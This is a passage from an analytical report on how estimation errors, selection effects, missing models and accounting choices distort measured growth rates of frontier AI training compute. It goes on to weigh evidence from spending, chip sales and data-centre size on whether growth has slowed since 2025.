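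That close fit is also evidence about the errors. If most of these records had independent errors as large as the Speculative label allows, the points should lie about 0.9 orders of magnitude or more from the line. Perhaps few of the records are Speculative, or the labels overstate the uncertainty, as the GPT-4 label appears to. Estimators may also have filled gaps with typical values, which pulls records towards the trend. The scatter would then understate the random error, and so would any interval calculated from it. The errors could also be large but shared across records. The fit alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

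The label's error belongs in the calculation when it cannot be estimated from the data. A line through two records passes exactly through both, so there is no scatter to measure and the labels are the only guide to the size of the error. The label's error is also needed when someone has measured the scatter among well-documented models and wants to know how uncertain the trend would be if future records were all Speculative.

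### Giving uncertain records less weight

Epoch AI marks Speculative models with a small question mark on its graph but keeps them. For its published fit to notable models, it excluded only those without a date or a compute figure and ran a simple regression, which gives Speculative and Confident records equal weight.

The usual alternative is weighted least squares, which multiplies each squared distance from the line by a weight. Hogg, Bovy and Lang (2010), in *Data analysis recipes*, give the standard version, in which the weight is 1 divided by the square of the record's error. They note that it is appropriate only if one coordinate has negligible error and the errors in the other follow bell curves of known width. Release dates are accurate enough to meet the first condition, but the second is doubtful because the confidence labels rest on judgment.

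The standard version also assumes that all the points would lie exactly on the line if the measurements were perfect. Training compute does not behave that way, and neither do many quantities in astronomy. Andreon and Hurn (2012), in *Measurement errors and scaling relations in astrophysics*, deal with this by modelling the true differences between objects separately from measurement noise. For training compute, the weight becomes:

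weight = 1 / (true scatter² + estimation error²)

A Confident record would count almost ten times as much as a Speculative one if there were no true scatter, and about five times as much if the true scatter were 0.3. For all notable models, the true scatter is probably above 1.5. At that level the ratio is at most about 1.3, so weighting would make little difference.

The benefit also depends on when the uncertain records occur. Suppose ten of the 20 models in the example are Confident and ten are Speculative. The Speculative ones could be every second model or the ten most recent.

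| Treatment of Speculative records | 90% interval if they are every second model | 90% interval if they are the latest ten |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 3.0x to 8.4x | 3.0x to 8.4x |
| Lower weight | 3.4x to 7.3x | 3.1x to 8.0x |
| Dropped | 3.3x to 7.6x | 2.2x to 11x |

When good and bad records alternate over time, even dropping the bad ones is better than giving all records equal weight. When the bad records are the most recent, dropping them makes the interval much wider, because the remaining models cover less than two years. Weighting still helps a little, but it moves the average date of the evidence from 2.0 to 1.3 years after the start of the period. If the growth rate changed during the period, the weighted line would describe the earlier years better than the later ones. The frontier data resemble this case, because most of the largest models since March 2023 have unconfirmed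 figures.

Hogg and colleagues describe another approach for data that may include a few badly wrong points. It estimates the probability that each point is bad and reduces that point's influence accordingly. This might suit leaks, which tend to be either roughly right or entirely false. But a developer's unusually large or small training run would look like a bad record, so the method would discount a real departure from the trend.

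### What is lost by dropping records

Uncertain records are rarely a random selection, so removing them can change the growth rate as well as its interval. For example, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the hardware and energy cost of training 41 frontier models had risen 2.4x a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0x to 2.9x). Many of those models ran on TPUs, Google's own chips. Google does not sell TPUs, so the researchers had to estimate their production cost, which made the totals for those models less certain.

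Leaving out the models trained on TPUs reduced the sample to 22 and raised the growth rate to 3.0x (2.4x to 3.7x), a statistically significant increase. Halving the sample would normally have widened the interval by over a third on a logarithmic scale, but it grew by only about a tenth because the remaining models lay closer to their trend line. The smaller sample therefore gives an almost equally precise estimate, but it leaves out most of the evidence about one of the largest developers, so the two growth rates may not measure the same thing.

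Keeping only confirmed training-compute figures would end the earlier list of leading models at Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024. Compute grew 3.2x a year from GPT-3 to that model, compared with 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The lower rate is based on better figures, but Llama 3.1-405B was not the largest model of its time, and the rate does not cover the following year.

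## Errors that push the growth rate up or down

Dropping uncertain records or giving them less weight helps when their errors differ from model to model, but does little when most recent estimates are wrong in the same direction, because the fitted line moves with them. The effect on the growth rate then depends on when this shared error begins and whether it grows.

### A change of method midway

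If every figure in a database were three times too high, the trend line would be about half an order of magnitude too high, but its slope, which gives the growth rate, would be correct. An error that affects only part of the period changes the slope. The frontier trend is based mostly on confirmed figures in its early part and mostly on outside estimates after March 2023, so any systematic error in the outside estimates distorts the growth rate.

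In the earlier example of 20 models released evenly over four years, suppose the compute estimates for the last ten are all three times too high, or 0.477 orders of magnitude. Each error affects the slope in proportion to the model's distance from the average release date. With these dates, an overestimate shared by the last ten models raises the slope by 0.357 times its size, here 0.17. True growth of 3.4x a year (a slope of 0.53) then appears as 5x (0.70).

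| Shared error in the later ten records | True growth if those records are too high | True growth if those records are too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 4.4x | 5.6x |
| 2x | 3.9x | 6.4x |
| 3x | 3.4x | 7.4x |
| 4x | 3.0x | 8.2x |
| 10x | 2.2x | 11x |

Recorded growth is 5x a year in every row. An error of 1.4x matches the average overestimate Epoch AI found when it tested benchmark imputation on models with known compute. An error of 4x matches the correction Nesov made to his Claude Opus 4 estimate in reply to backslashN.

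Such a tilt barely shows in the data. If true scatter is 0.30 orders of magnitude and the records have no other errors, a threefold jump halfway through raises the scatter around the fitted line only to 0.32, a difference too small to detect with twenty models. The 90% interval would run from about 4.0x to 6.3x and exclude the true rate of 3.4x.

For other dates, a good approximation with evenly spaced models is:

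change in slope ≈ 6 × f × (1 − f) × d / T

Here f is the share of the period before the error begins, d is the error in orders of magnitude and T is the length of the period in years. The effect is largest when the error begins halfway through the period, and it shrinks as the period lengthens. Suppose a series runs from January 2020 to July 2025 and shows growth of 5x per year. If estimates from March 2023 onward were 2.3 times too high, true growth would be 4x, and if they were half the true values, it would be 6x. Those rates are the ends of the interval that Epoch AI publishes for frontier language models, so a shared error well within the range allowed by the Confident label could matter as much as the chance variation that the interval covers.

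### Comparison models that go out of date

A shared error can also grow over time. If the estimates become another 1.5 times too high every year, the recorded growth rate is 1.5 times the true one. Benchmark imputation can cause this kind of drift, because it infers a model's compute from older models with similar scores. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of g each year. If the comparison models stay the same, the method treats the efficiency gain as extra compute:

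recorded growth = true growth × g

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a widely used estimate of g in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5, at its high setting, has 2.65.

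They then related capability C to training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The parameter k describes how much capability increases with compute when the methods stay the same, and b describes the quality of the methods. To measure k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's families (LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), since models in a family share algorithms and data. Each family had four models. The average k was 0.168, which means ten times as much compute adds 0.39 to capability.

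With k fixed, b follows for every model with a compute figure. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Compute would have to multiply by the following factor to produce the same gain:

g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

So a developer needed only about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability.

This estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on 12 models. The LLaMA family alone gives a g of about 5, Llama 2 gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Together, their confidence intervals run from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. They left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, but including them changed the central estimate only to 5. Measuring k across all models with compute figures gave 2.7, which probably understates g because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods.

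*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a higher efficiency gain of 16x to 60x a year between 2023 and 2025. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. This catch-up rate may be much faster than the efficiency gain at the frontier, because later developers can copy known methods and train on the outputs of stronger models.

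The estimate of g also depends on the compute records. In Ho and colleagues' data, frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, which at k = 0.168 is equivalent to a 26-fold annual increase in compute. That increase combines growth in actual compute with better methods, so if recorded compute growth is too high by some factor, g is too low by the same factor. An analyst who imputed every compute figure from a fixed set of comparison models would attribute the whole 26-fold increase to compute.

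Suppose that in the four-year example the first ten figures are exact and the last ten are imputed from comparison models from the midpoint. The fitted growth rate is then too high by a factor of √g, or 2.4 if g is 6, so recorded growth of 5x would mean true growth of 2.0x. Databases mix methods, which weakens the effect. If about half of the later records were imputed, the factor would be about 1.6 and true growth about 3.2x.

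Epoch AI reduces this error by leaving models less efficient than Llama 3 out of the comparison group. If g is 6, the estimate for a model released six months after its comparison models would still be 2.4 times too high, and with a one-year gap it would be six times too high. If the gap were always six months, though, the error would be constant, and the growth rate would be correct wherever imputation covered the whole period.

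Imputation could greatly overestimate the training compute of reasoning models. On Ho and colleagues' scale, OpenAI's o1 at its high setting scores 0.51 above GPT-4o, which corresponds to 21 times as much compute. But Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o and that the extra reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. This gap is a good reason for Epoch's rule against imputing compute for reasoning models.

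Without that rule, the method would also have produced a false acceleration. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index grew 90% faster from April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Ho and colleagues found a similar break in the same month, with capability growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. With fixed comparison models and k at 0.168, imputed compute growth would have jumped from 8x to 60x a year.

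Differences between developers can make an imputed compute figure too high or too low. According to Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Using Grok 4 as the comparison would therefore make GPT-5's figure about five times too high. GPT-4.5 may show the opposite error, since the compute estimate based on its test scores is only a quarter of the one based on its likely hardware. But efficiency has improved across the industry, so imputed figures should tend to be too high when the comparison models are older. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, so comparison models could go out of date faster.

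### Choosing the frontier by estimated size

Epoch AI picks frontier models by recorded compute, which favors models whose compute was overestimated. The selected estimates are therefore too high on average, even when errors are independent and the estimates for all models are unbiased.

If five models are equally large and the errors in their estimates are independent, an analyst who takes the highest estimate as the frontier will overestimate it on average. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. The error in a Speculative record has a standard deviation of 0.91 orders of magnitude, so the highest estimate will typically be too high by 1.06 orders of magnitude, or about 11x. The error is smaller if the models differ in size, because the highest estimate then often belongs to a model that really is larger.

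| Label of all five records | Overestimate if the models are equally large | Overestimate if true sizes scatter by 0.3 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 2.2x | 1.4x |
| Likely | 5.1x | 2.8x |
| Speculative | 11x | 5.8x |

The last column compares the highest recorded figure with the true compute of the largest model. The recorded figure is too high in every row, but this changes the slope only if the quality of the records changes. Suppose each of the 20 points in the four-year example is the highest of five records, and the labels change from Confident to Speculative halfway through. With true sizes scattered by 0.3 orders of magnitude, true growth of 3.0x a year would appear as 5x. If the records then stayed Speculative, the error would gradually stop affecting the slope as the older Confident records left the period.

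The real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI's frontier group has five or ten members instead of one, so a single extreme estimate affects it less. One of the highest figures, for Grok-3, is also among the better documented. Frontier records fit their trend line closely, which suggests smaller errors too. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because selecting only the highest records also narrows the scatter.

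A model whose training compute is overestimated can also take a place in the frontier that should have gone to a larger model. If the estimate is 11 times too high and compute grows 5x a year, the error lasts about 18 months before typical new models catch up.

Analysts could avoid this bias by choosing models without looking at their estimated compute, for example by taking each major developer's flagship model every year. The estimates would still contain random errors, but those errors would not affect which models entered the sample.

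The same mechanism works in reverse in studies of efficiency. MIRI looks for the models that reached a given capability with the least compute, so models whose compute is underestimated are more likely to set its trend. If estimates become noisier, the models that use the least compute will appear to use even less, and algorithmic progress will look faster than it is.

### Models missing from the record

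Models without a compute figure, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, can't enter the frontier ranking. Charts of released models also omit models that developers keep internal. As 机器之心 reports, Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. OpenAI also has an unreleased model that predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither company has said how much compute these models took, and better algorithms could explain some or all of the improvement.

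Missing models lower the recorded frontier by an amount that depends on which ones are missing. If five of ten models drop out at random, and the models' true sizes scatter by 0.3 orders of magnitude, the largest remaining model is on average only 1.3 times smaller than the largest of the original ten. If the five largest drop out, it is over three times smaller. If the largest models began to go missing in this way halfway through the four-year example, true growth of about 7.5x a year would appear as 5x.

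The models without compute figures come from OpenAI and Google, which can afford very large runs, so it is optimistic to assume the figures are missing at random. But the most capable models are not necessarily the largest. Epoch AI estimates that o3 used less than about 6e25 FLOP, under an eighth of the figure for Grok 4, so adding it would not raise the record for training compute.

For notable models as a whole, missing records can instead push the growth rate up. If Epoch AI's data is missing more of the small models from recent years than from earlier ones, the average recorded model has grown partly because of those gaps.

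Changes in the sample have a particularly strong effect on yearly medians. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, used a February 2026 copy of Epoch's notable models to set the growth rate in a model of competition between countries. The number of models with a compute figure fell from 65 for 2023 to 37 for 2025. Their yearly figures give very different growth rates depending on the statistic:

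| Statistic (FLOP) | 2023 (65 models) | 2024 (48 models) | 2025 (37 models) | Growth, 2023 to 2024 | Growth, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 4.9e16 | 5.9e20 | 9.6e21 | 12,000x | 16x |
| Median | 6.3e22 | 3.0e24 | 4.1e24 | 48x | 1.35x |
| Mean | 2.1e24 | 6.2e24 | 4.0e25 | 3.0x | 6.5x |
| Largest | 5.0e25 | 3.8e25 | 5.0e26 | 0.76x | 13x |

Growth seems to have almost stopped in 2025 when measured by the median, but to have sped up when measured by the mean or the maximum. Averaged over the two years, the median grew 8x a year, the mean 4.4x and the maximum 3.2x. Clancy and Naugle attribute the 48-fold jump to the arrival and rapid development of large language models, and use 1.35x as their growth factor for notable models. They acknowledge that developers' growing secrecy may have affected the highest and lowest values.

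Part of the jump probably occurred because very small models dropped out of the sample. Notable models scatter by about 1.8 orders of magnitude around their trend. With that much scatter, removing the smallest 17 of 65 models would raise the median about fourfold without any developer training a larger model, and removing the largest 17 would lower it by the same factor. The median's growth in any one year is therefore a poor measure of how fast developers are scaling up.

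### What counts as training compute

Even with complete information about a training run, two people can give different compute totals if they count different things. Besides pretraining and post-training, developers use compute for work that Epoch AI leaves out of its totals, such as generating synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another). Leaving out one use of compute makes the estimated growth rate too low if that use's share of the total is rising.

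Post-training has probably had the largest effect of this kind. In 2025, Epoch AI wrote that pretraining had made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, a rate that cannot last long once this training uses a large share of a company's chips.

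Epoch AI's total should include post-training compute, but estimators often have no evidence of how much there was. Multiplying parameters by pretraining tokens covers only pretraining. The database also has a separate column for fine-tuning compute, and Epoch AI decides what belongs there partly from developers' descriptions, so similar work by two developers could be counted differently. If the figures covered only pretraining while post-training rose from 5% of the total in the first half of the four-year example to 50% in the second, true growth of 6.3x a year would appear as 5x.

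Synthetic data usually makes less difference. Generating it for phi-4, a Microsoft model that depended unusually heavily on such data, took about 25% as much compute as pretraining. If every developer had started using that much compute for synthetic data halfway through the example, growth would be 5.4x instead of 5x. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but US President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not.

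It is harder to decide what to count for a distilled model, because it depends on the training of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of Google's language model BERT with about 3% of BERT's training compute. Including BERT's training would make DistilBERT's total over 30 times larger. This choice has little effect on the frontier trend if the larger model is also in the database. But if a company keeps the larger model private and releases only the distilled one, the database could miss the company's largest training run.

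Operations on numbers with fewer bits are faster but less precise, yet Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit or 32-bit one. A developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training on H100s could therefore record twice the training compute with the same chips in the same time. If everyone switched halfway through the example, growth from other causes would be only 3.9x when recorded growth was 5x. With the 4.4-fold speedup of Nvidia's Rubin chips, it would be 2.9x.

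Under Epoch's definition, this is real growth, not an error. The trend becomes misleading when someone uses it to infer how many chips developers used or what they spent. The older data contain a similar change, since developers typically trained in 32-bit format before 2019 and later moved to 16-bit.

A wrong guess about the format is an error under any definition. Without knowing which formats developers use, nobody can say whether wrong guesses more often make the estimates too high or too low.

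### Which errors matter most

For models released up to mid-2025, the upward errors were probably larger than the downward ones. Comparison models tend to be older than the models under study, selection favors overestimates, and Anthropic has said that outsiders typically overestimate its models' compute. Uncounted post-training and synthetic data usually added at most tens of percent to a model's training compute in those years. If estimates after March 2023 were, on net, 1.5 to 2 times too high, recorded growth of 5x a year from 2020 to mid-2025 would mean true growth of about 4.1x to 4.5x a year.

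That range is a judgment based on uneven evidence. Anthropic could speak only for Claude, and the estimates for GPT-4 and Grok-3 rest on reports about hardware, so outdated comparison models cannot have inflated them. The reported size of either cluster could be too high or too low. A single large undisclosed training run could also cancel much of the upward bias at the end of the series.

For 2026, missing runs and uncounted training are more likely to make the recorded frontier too low. Grok 4 is still the largest known run, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both built stronger models without disclosing their compute. Some of those models may be smaller than their capabilities suggest, because algorithms have improved. Post-training has also had time to become a much larger share of total training compute.

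## Whether a slowdown or an acceleration could go unseen

A single line fitted to six years of data averages over any change in the growth rate. To look for a change, analysts fit a line that can bend and test whether the bend improves the fit by more than chance would. This test needs many models over a long period, but the last two years of frontier data include too few models and cover too short a time.

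### How analysts test for a change

In its May 2024 study, Epoch AI compared four shapes on the logarithmic scale:

- a straight line, which means a constant growth rate
- a kinked line, which changes slope at one date
- a broken line, which can also jump up or down at that date
- a hyperbolic curve, which keeps getting steeper

For the kinked and broken lines, Epoch chose the date that gave the best fit, as long as at least ten models remained on each side. A more flexible shape nearly always fits more closely, even if the true rate never changed. Epoch therefore compared the shapes by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and subtracts a penalty for every extra parameter. It repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data. The results for the kinked line were:

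| Models | Growth with no break | Growth after the break (90% interval) | Best date for the break | Resamples that favor a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 4.1x | 5.6x (3.9x to over 100,000x) | December 2018 | 42% |
| Frontier models | 5.3x | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | January 2018 | 100% |
| Frontier models without two AlphaGo systems | 5.3x | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | January 2018 | 100% |
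| Ten largest language models | 10.0x | 5.0x (3.1x to 7.3x) | June 2020 | 98% |
| Google DeepMind's top models | 4.9x | 3.5x (2.5x to 9.7x) | January 2018 | 100% |

The slowdown among frontier models is clear. Without the AlphaGo systems, the BIC difference corresponds to odds of tens of thousands to one in favor of a kink. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had already found slower growth after about 2017 in a 2023 analysis of Epoch's data. The size of the slowdown is less certain. Estimates of growth after the break range from 3.3x to 4.8x a year, depending on whether the fit includes the AlphaGo systems and whether the line is allowed to jump at the break. Epoch prefers 4.2x. It suggests, though not confidently, that developers at first had far more computing power than their experiments used, and that growth slowed once runs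 passed about 1e22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters.

For notable models the test is inconclusive. The odds based on BIC are about 20 to 1 for a constant rate, but a kinked line with faster recent growth is the preferred model in 42% of the resamples. A standard significance test also supports the kink, with a p-value of 0.01, although that test isn't strictly valid when the analyst picks the break date from the same data. Epoch concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration. The absurd upper end of the interval, over 100,000x a year, probably comes from resamples with a break in late 2023, which leaves only a few months of models after it.

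Different criteria can also give different results. For Google DeepMind, BIC favors a kinked line over a straight one in every resample, but the kinked line predicts held-out models slightly worse, so Epoch kept the straight line. Epoch also checked whether Gemini Ultra marked an acceleration at Google and found no decisive evidence.

None of these tests can distinguish a change in how much compute developers used from a change in how outsiders estimated it. If all estimates from 2023 onward were too high by the same factor, the best fit would be a line with a jump in 2023, whereas if the error grew steadily from then on, the line would change slope.

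### How large a change has to be

Epoch could detect the 2018 slowdown because it had six to eight years of data on each side. Much less data is available for a recent change. Suppose developers release ten frontier models at even intervals over two years and another ten over the next two. As in the earlier examples, true scatter is 0.3 orders of magnitude and growth starts at 5x a year. An analyst fits a line to each window and counts the change as real if the 90% interval for the difference between the slopes excludes zero.

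With Confident records, the combined scatter is 0.42. For ten models over two years, √S is 2.02, so each slope has a standard error of 0.207. The difference between two independent slopes is less certain than either:

standard error of the difference = √(0.207² + 0.207²) = 0.292

Multiplying by 1.645 gives 0.48. The slope must therefore fall from 0.70 to 0.22, which means that growth must fall from 5x to about 1.7x a year. The same calculation for other labels gives:

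| Records in the two windows | Growth must fall from 5x to | Or rise from 5x to |
|---|---|---|
| All exact | 2.3x | 11x |
| All Confident | 1.7x | 15x |
| Confident, then Likely | 1.1x | 22x |
| Confident, then Speculative | 0.7x | 35x |

In the last row, the largest models would have to shrink by 30% a year before the test detected anything. Even with exact records, the test misses a halving of the growth rate, so poor estimates are only part of the problem. Ten models over two years are also too few.

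These thresholds also understate how large a change must be to be detected reliably. If the true change is exactly as large as the table requires, an analyst will miss it half the time. For an 80% chance of detection with Confident records, growth would have to stop altogether. The analyst in this example also knows when the change happened, but in practice would have to estimate the date from the data.

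To detect a fall from 5x to 2.5x, the analyst would need about 30 models with Confident estimates in each window. If the estimates in the second window were Speculative, the analyst would need about 95 in each, more than a list limited to the largest few models at any time can supply. Waiting helps more than adding models. With 20 models over four years on each side, the analyst could detect a fall to 3.3x if all the estimates were Confident, or to 2.4x if the later ones were Speculative, but the slowdown would be four years old by then.

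A shared error that began between the two windows would have to be nearly fourfold to be detectable, even if all the records were otherwise rated Confident.

### The record since GPT-3

The largest recorded training run grew 4.2x a year from GPT-3, at about 3e23 FLOP, to Grok 4, at about 5e26. If nobody has trained a larger model since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, average growth from GPT-3 to December 2026 falls to 3.1x a year. In that case, the record would have risen by less than 10% in nearly 22 months, because Grok-3 had already reached 4.6e26 FLOP in February 2025.

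A flat stretch is not unusual in itself, since the record stood for 14 months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra before Grok-3 raised it ninefold. Grok 4's listing as the largest known run in an Epoch AI summary may also be out of date. That summary lists New Carlisle, an Amazon site built for Anthropic, as the largest data center, but Epoch's November dashboard lists a different one.

The long-run rate is a poor guide to what has happened since Grok 4. The table shows how the two rates would depend on the largest run that any developer had completed by December 2026:

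| Largest run by December 2026 (FLOP) | Annual growth since GPT-3 | Annual growth since Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5e26 (Grok 4 still largest) | 3.1x | None |
| 1e27 | 3.5x | 1.6x |
| 3e27 | 4.1x | 3.6x |
| 5e27 | 4.4x | 5.1x |
| 1.3e28 | 5.1x | 10x |

A complete stop and a doubling of the growth rate look very different in the last column but differ by less than a factor of two in the middle column. A regression over the whole period similarly smooths out the difference, and new models that enter the database without a compute figure have no effect on the fitted line. A published rate that stays at 5x may therefore reflect a lack of new figures as much as continued growth.

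### Largest models and best models

The measured growth rate also depends on whether "frontier" means the largest models or the most capable. In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, or growth of under 1.6x a year. The trend of 5x a year would have produced a 56-fold increase over the same period.

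Epoch explains the gap by pointing out that the largest models weren't always the best. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, exceeded the threefold limit without clearly outperforming its rivals. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5.

Growth in training compute probably slowed sharply for the most capable models, and the headline rate did not show it. The evidence consists of outside estimates, but the conclusion holds even if they are imprecise. If the true limit were nine times GPT-4's compute instead of three, growth would still have been only 2.4x a year.

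### A slowdown, a pause or hidden runs

The flat record has at least three possible explanations. First, developers may no longer gain enough from larger runs to justify the cost. Grok 4 used more pretraining compute than its rivals, yet Transformer reported that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP also fits this explanation.

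Another possibility is that growth paused while developers made improvements that needed less compute and waited for chips. According to Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a 1e27 FLOP training run would need at least 200,000, probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed chips to test new methods and to serve customers, which by one estimate took 44% of its computing power. Josh You did not expect a 1e27 FLOP run before 2027. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that growth would return to its earlier trend because reinforcement learning was expanding fast enough to soon take up a large part of the training budget. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

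The third explanation is that larger training runs exist but nobody outside the companies knows their size. OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-5 without disclosing their training compute. Some people suggested in 2025 that xAI had already completed a run of about 1e27 FLOP, but Transformer called this dubious because other estimates were closer to 1e26. If Grok 4 had used 1e27 FLOP, training compute would have grown 4.9x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4 instead of 4.2x.

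More than one of these explanations could be true. Anthropic may have found large runs unnecessary for most of its products, while OpenAI may have paused them and then resumed. The compute records aren't enough to determine which explanations are right, so the next step is to look at what developers buy and build.

### Spending and chips

A company's largest training run depends on three quantities:

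largest run = compute spending × operations per dollar × share of spending on that run

Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the institute's recent findings, puts the growth of compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. On its dashboard, updated in November 2026, Epoch estimates that each year since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49x as much performance as the year before. Multiplying these growth rates implies that the computing power the companies pay for has grown about 6x a year at Anthropic and 4.5x at OpenAI. Both figures are rough, since the chip estimate corrects for inflation and rental prices may not follow purchase prices.

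Data on electricity supports a similar conclusion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data-center power grew 3x a year from 2023 to 2025. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, or about 2.5x to 3x growth in a year. Because newer chips do more work per watt, Epoch expects computing power to grow about 4x again over the year.

The leading companies could therefore have kept their largest runs growing at close to 5x a year without devoting a larger share of their resources to them. If the largest run really has not grown since mid-2025, the cause is more likely the companies' own choice or the time needed to prepare a run than an overall shortage of compute.

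The share of spending that goes to the largest training run is missing from the data. Epoch AI divides spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs, but the research compute category combines experiments with final training runs. For OpenAI, Epoch's GPT-5 analysis puts research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than $500 million to train, which is less than a tenth of the 2024 amount.

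A share that small can change a lot without affecting the total. Spending and run size have already moved in opposite directions. OpenAI's research compute budget rose about 1.8x between 2024 and 2025, while its flagship model went from GPT-4.5 to the smaller GPT-5. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, counting experiments.

Spending sets only a loose upper limit on training compute, as in the earlier example of Anthropic's quarterly budget. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. A tenth of the 2026 amount would buy roughly 3.6e27 FLOP at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization.

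For companies with other large businesses, even the total is uncertain. The same analysis puts Google DeepMind's total at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100 chips). The range is wide because Google does not publish how it divides its chips among AI research, cloud customers and its own products.

Chip sales limit the computing power available to the AI industry as a whole. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You report in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. This slowdown is visible in data that do not depend on developers' disclosures about their models.

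Training runs can grow faster than chip sales if the biggest developers take a rising share of all chips or train for longer, and both have happened. But runs cannot outpace sales forever, because if the largest run grows 5x a year and sales grow 2.5x, the run's size relative to the world's new computing power doubles every year.

There are currently more than enough chips for a hidden training run of 1e27 FLOP or more. Epoch estimates that Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

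### The largest data centers

Data center buildings put a tighter limit on how large a slowdown or acceleration could go unseen. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, found that training compute had grown mainly through larger machines, the biggest of which had more than 100,000 chips. Outsiders can observe the buildings that house such machines through satellite images, permits and company announcements, even if the developer says nothing about the models it trains there.

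The largest known site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch's dashboard puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If all of it worked on one run for 90 days at 40% utilization, the total would be:

1.5e6 × 90 × 86,400 × 1e15 × 0.40 = 4.7e27 FLOP

That is almost exactly the 5e27 FLOP that the 5x trend predicts for December 2026. A run of 1e27 FLOP would take less than three weeks. The trend is therefore still physically possible, but only just, and only one known site was that large at the time of Epoch's estimate. The calculation is not evidence that SpaceXAI has used the site this way.

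By the same figures, a large acceleration would be hard to hide. If the largest run had grown 10x a year since Grok 4, it would have reached about 1.3e28 FLOP. A run that size would take Colossus 2 about eight months at full size. A developer could combine several sites, but Transformer notes that training across data centers is less efficient, and the sites would still be visible.

Measurements of hardware make it much easier to rule out very fast growth in training runs than to rule out slow growth. An enormous data center might be training one huge model, running thousands of experiments or answering customers' questions, and its size and power consumption alone are not enough to tell which.

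### The length of training runs

Developers have also trained models for longer. Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models had lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, based on 38 models whose training time it could estimate. It attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If compute grows 5x a year, a 1.4x yearly increase in run length accounts for closer to a fifth of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

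Growth from longer training runs has a limit. Chips and algorithms improve during a run, so a developer that starts later with better ones can overtake a developer that started earlier. Epoch estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier training runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year. Developers might make up the difference by using more chips. If they did not, an analyst with five Confident frontier models a year would need about four and a half years of data on each side of the change to detect the slowdown in the compute records, and almost seven if the later records were Speculative. A slowdown that began in 2027 might go undetected until the early 2030s. Analysts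 could detect it sooner from estimates of run length, but those also depend on what developers disclose.

### Pretraining loss

OpenAI and Anthropic have published pretraining losses measured directly on their models. This loss falls as a model gets better at predicting text. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gave the company's figures back to GPT-3.5. All 13 models were tested on the same data, taken from OpenAI's own code, so the figures are more consistent than a database of outside estimates can be.

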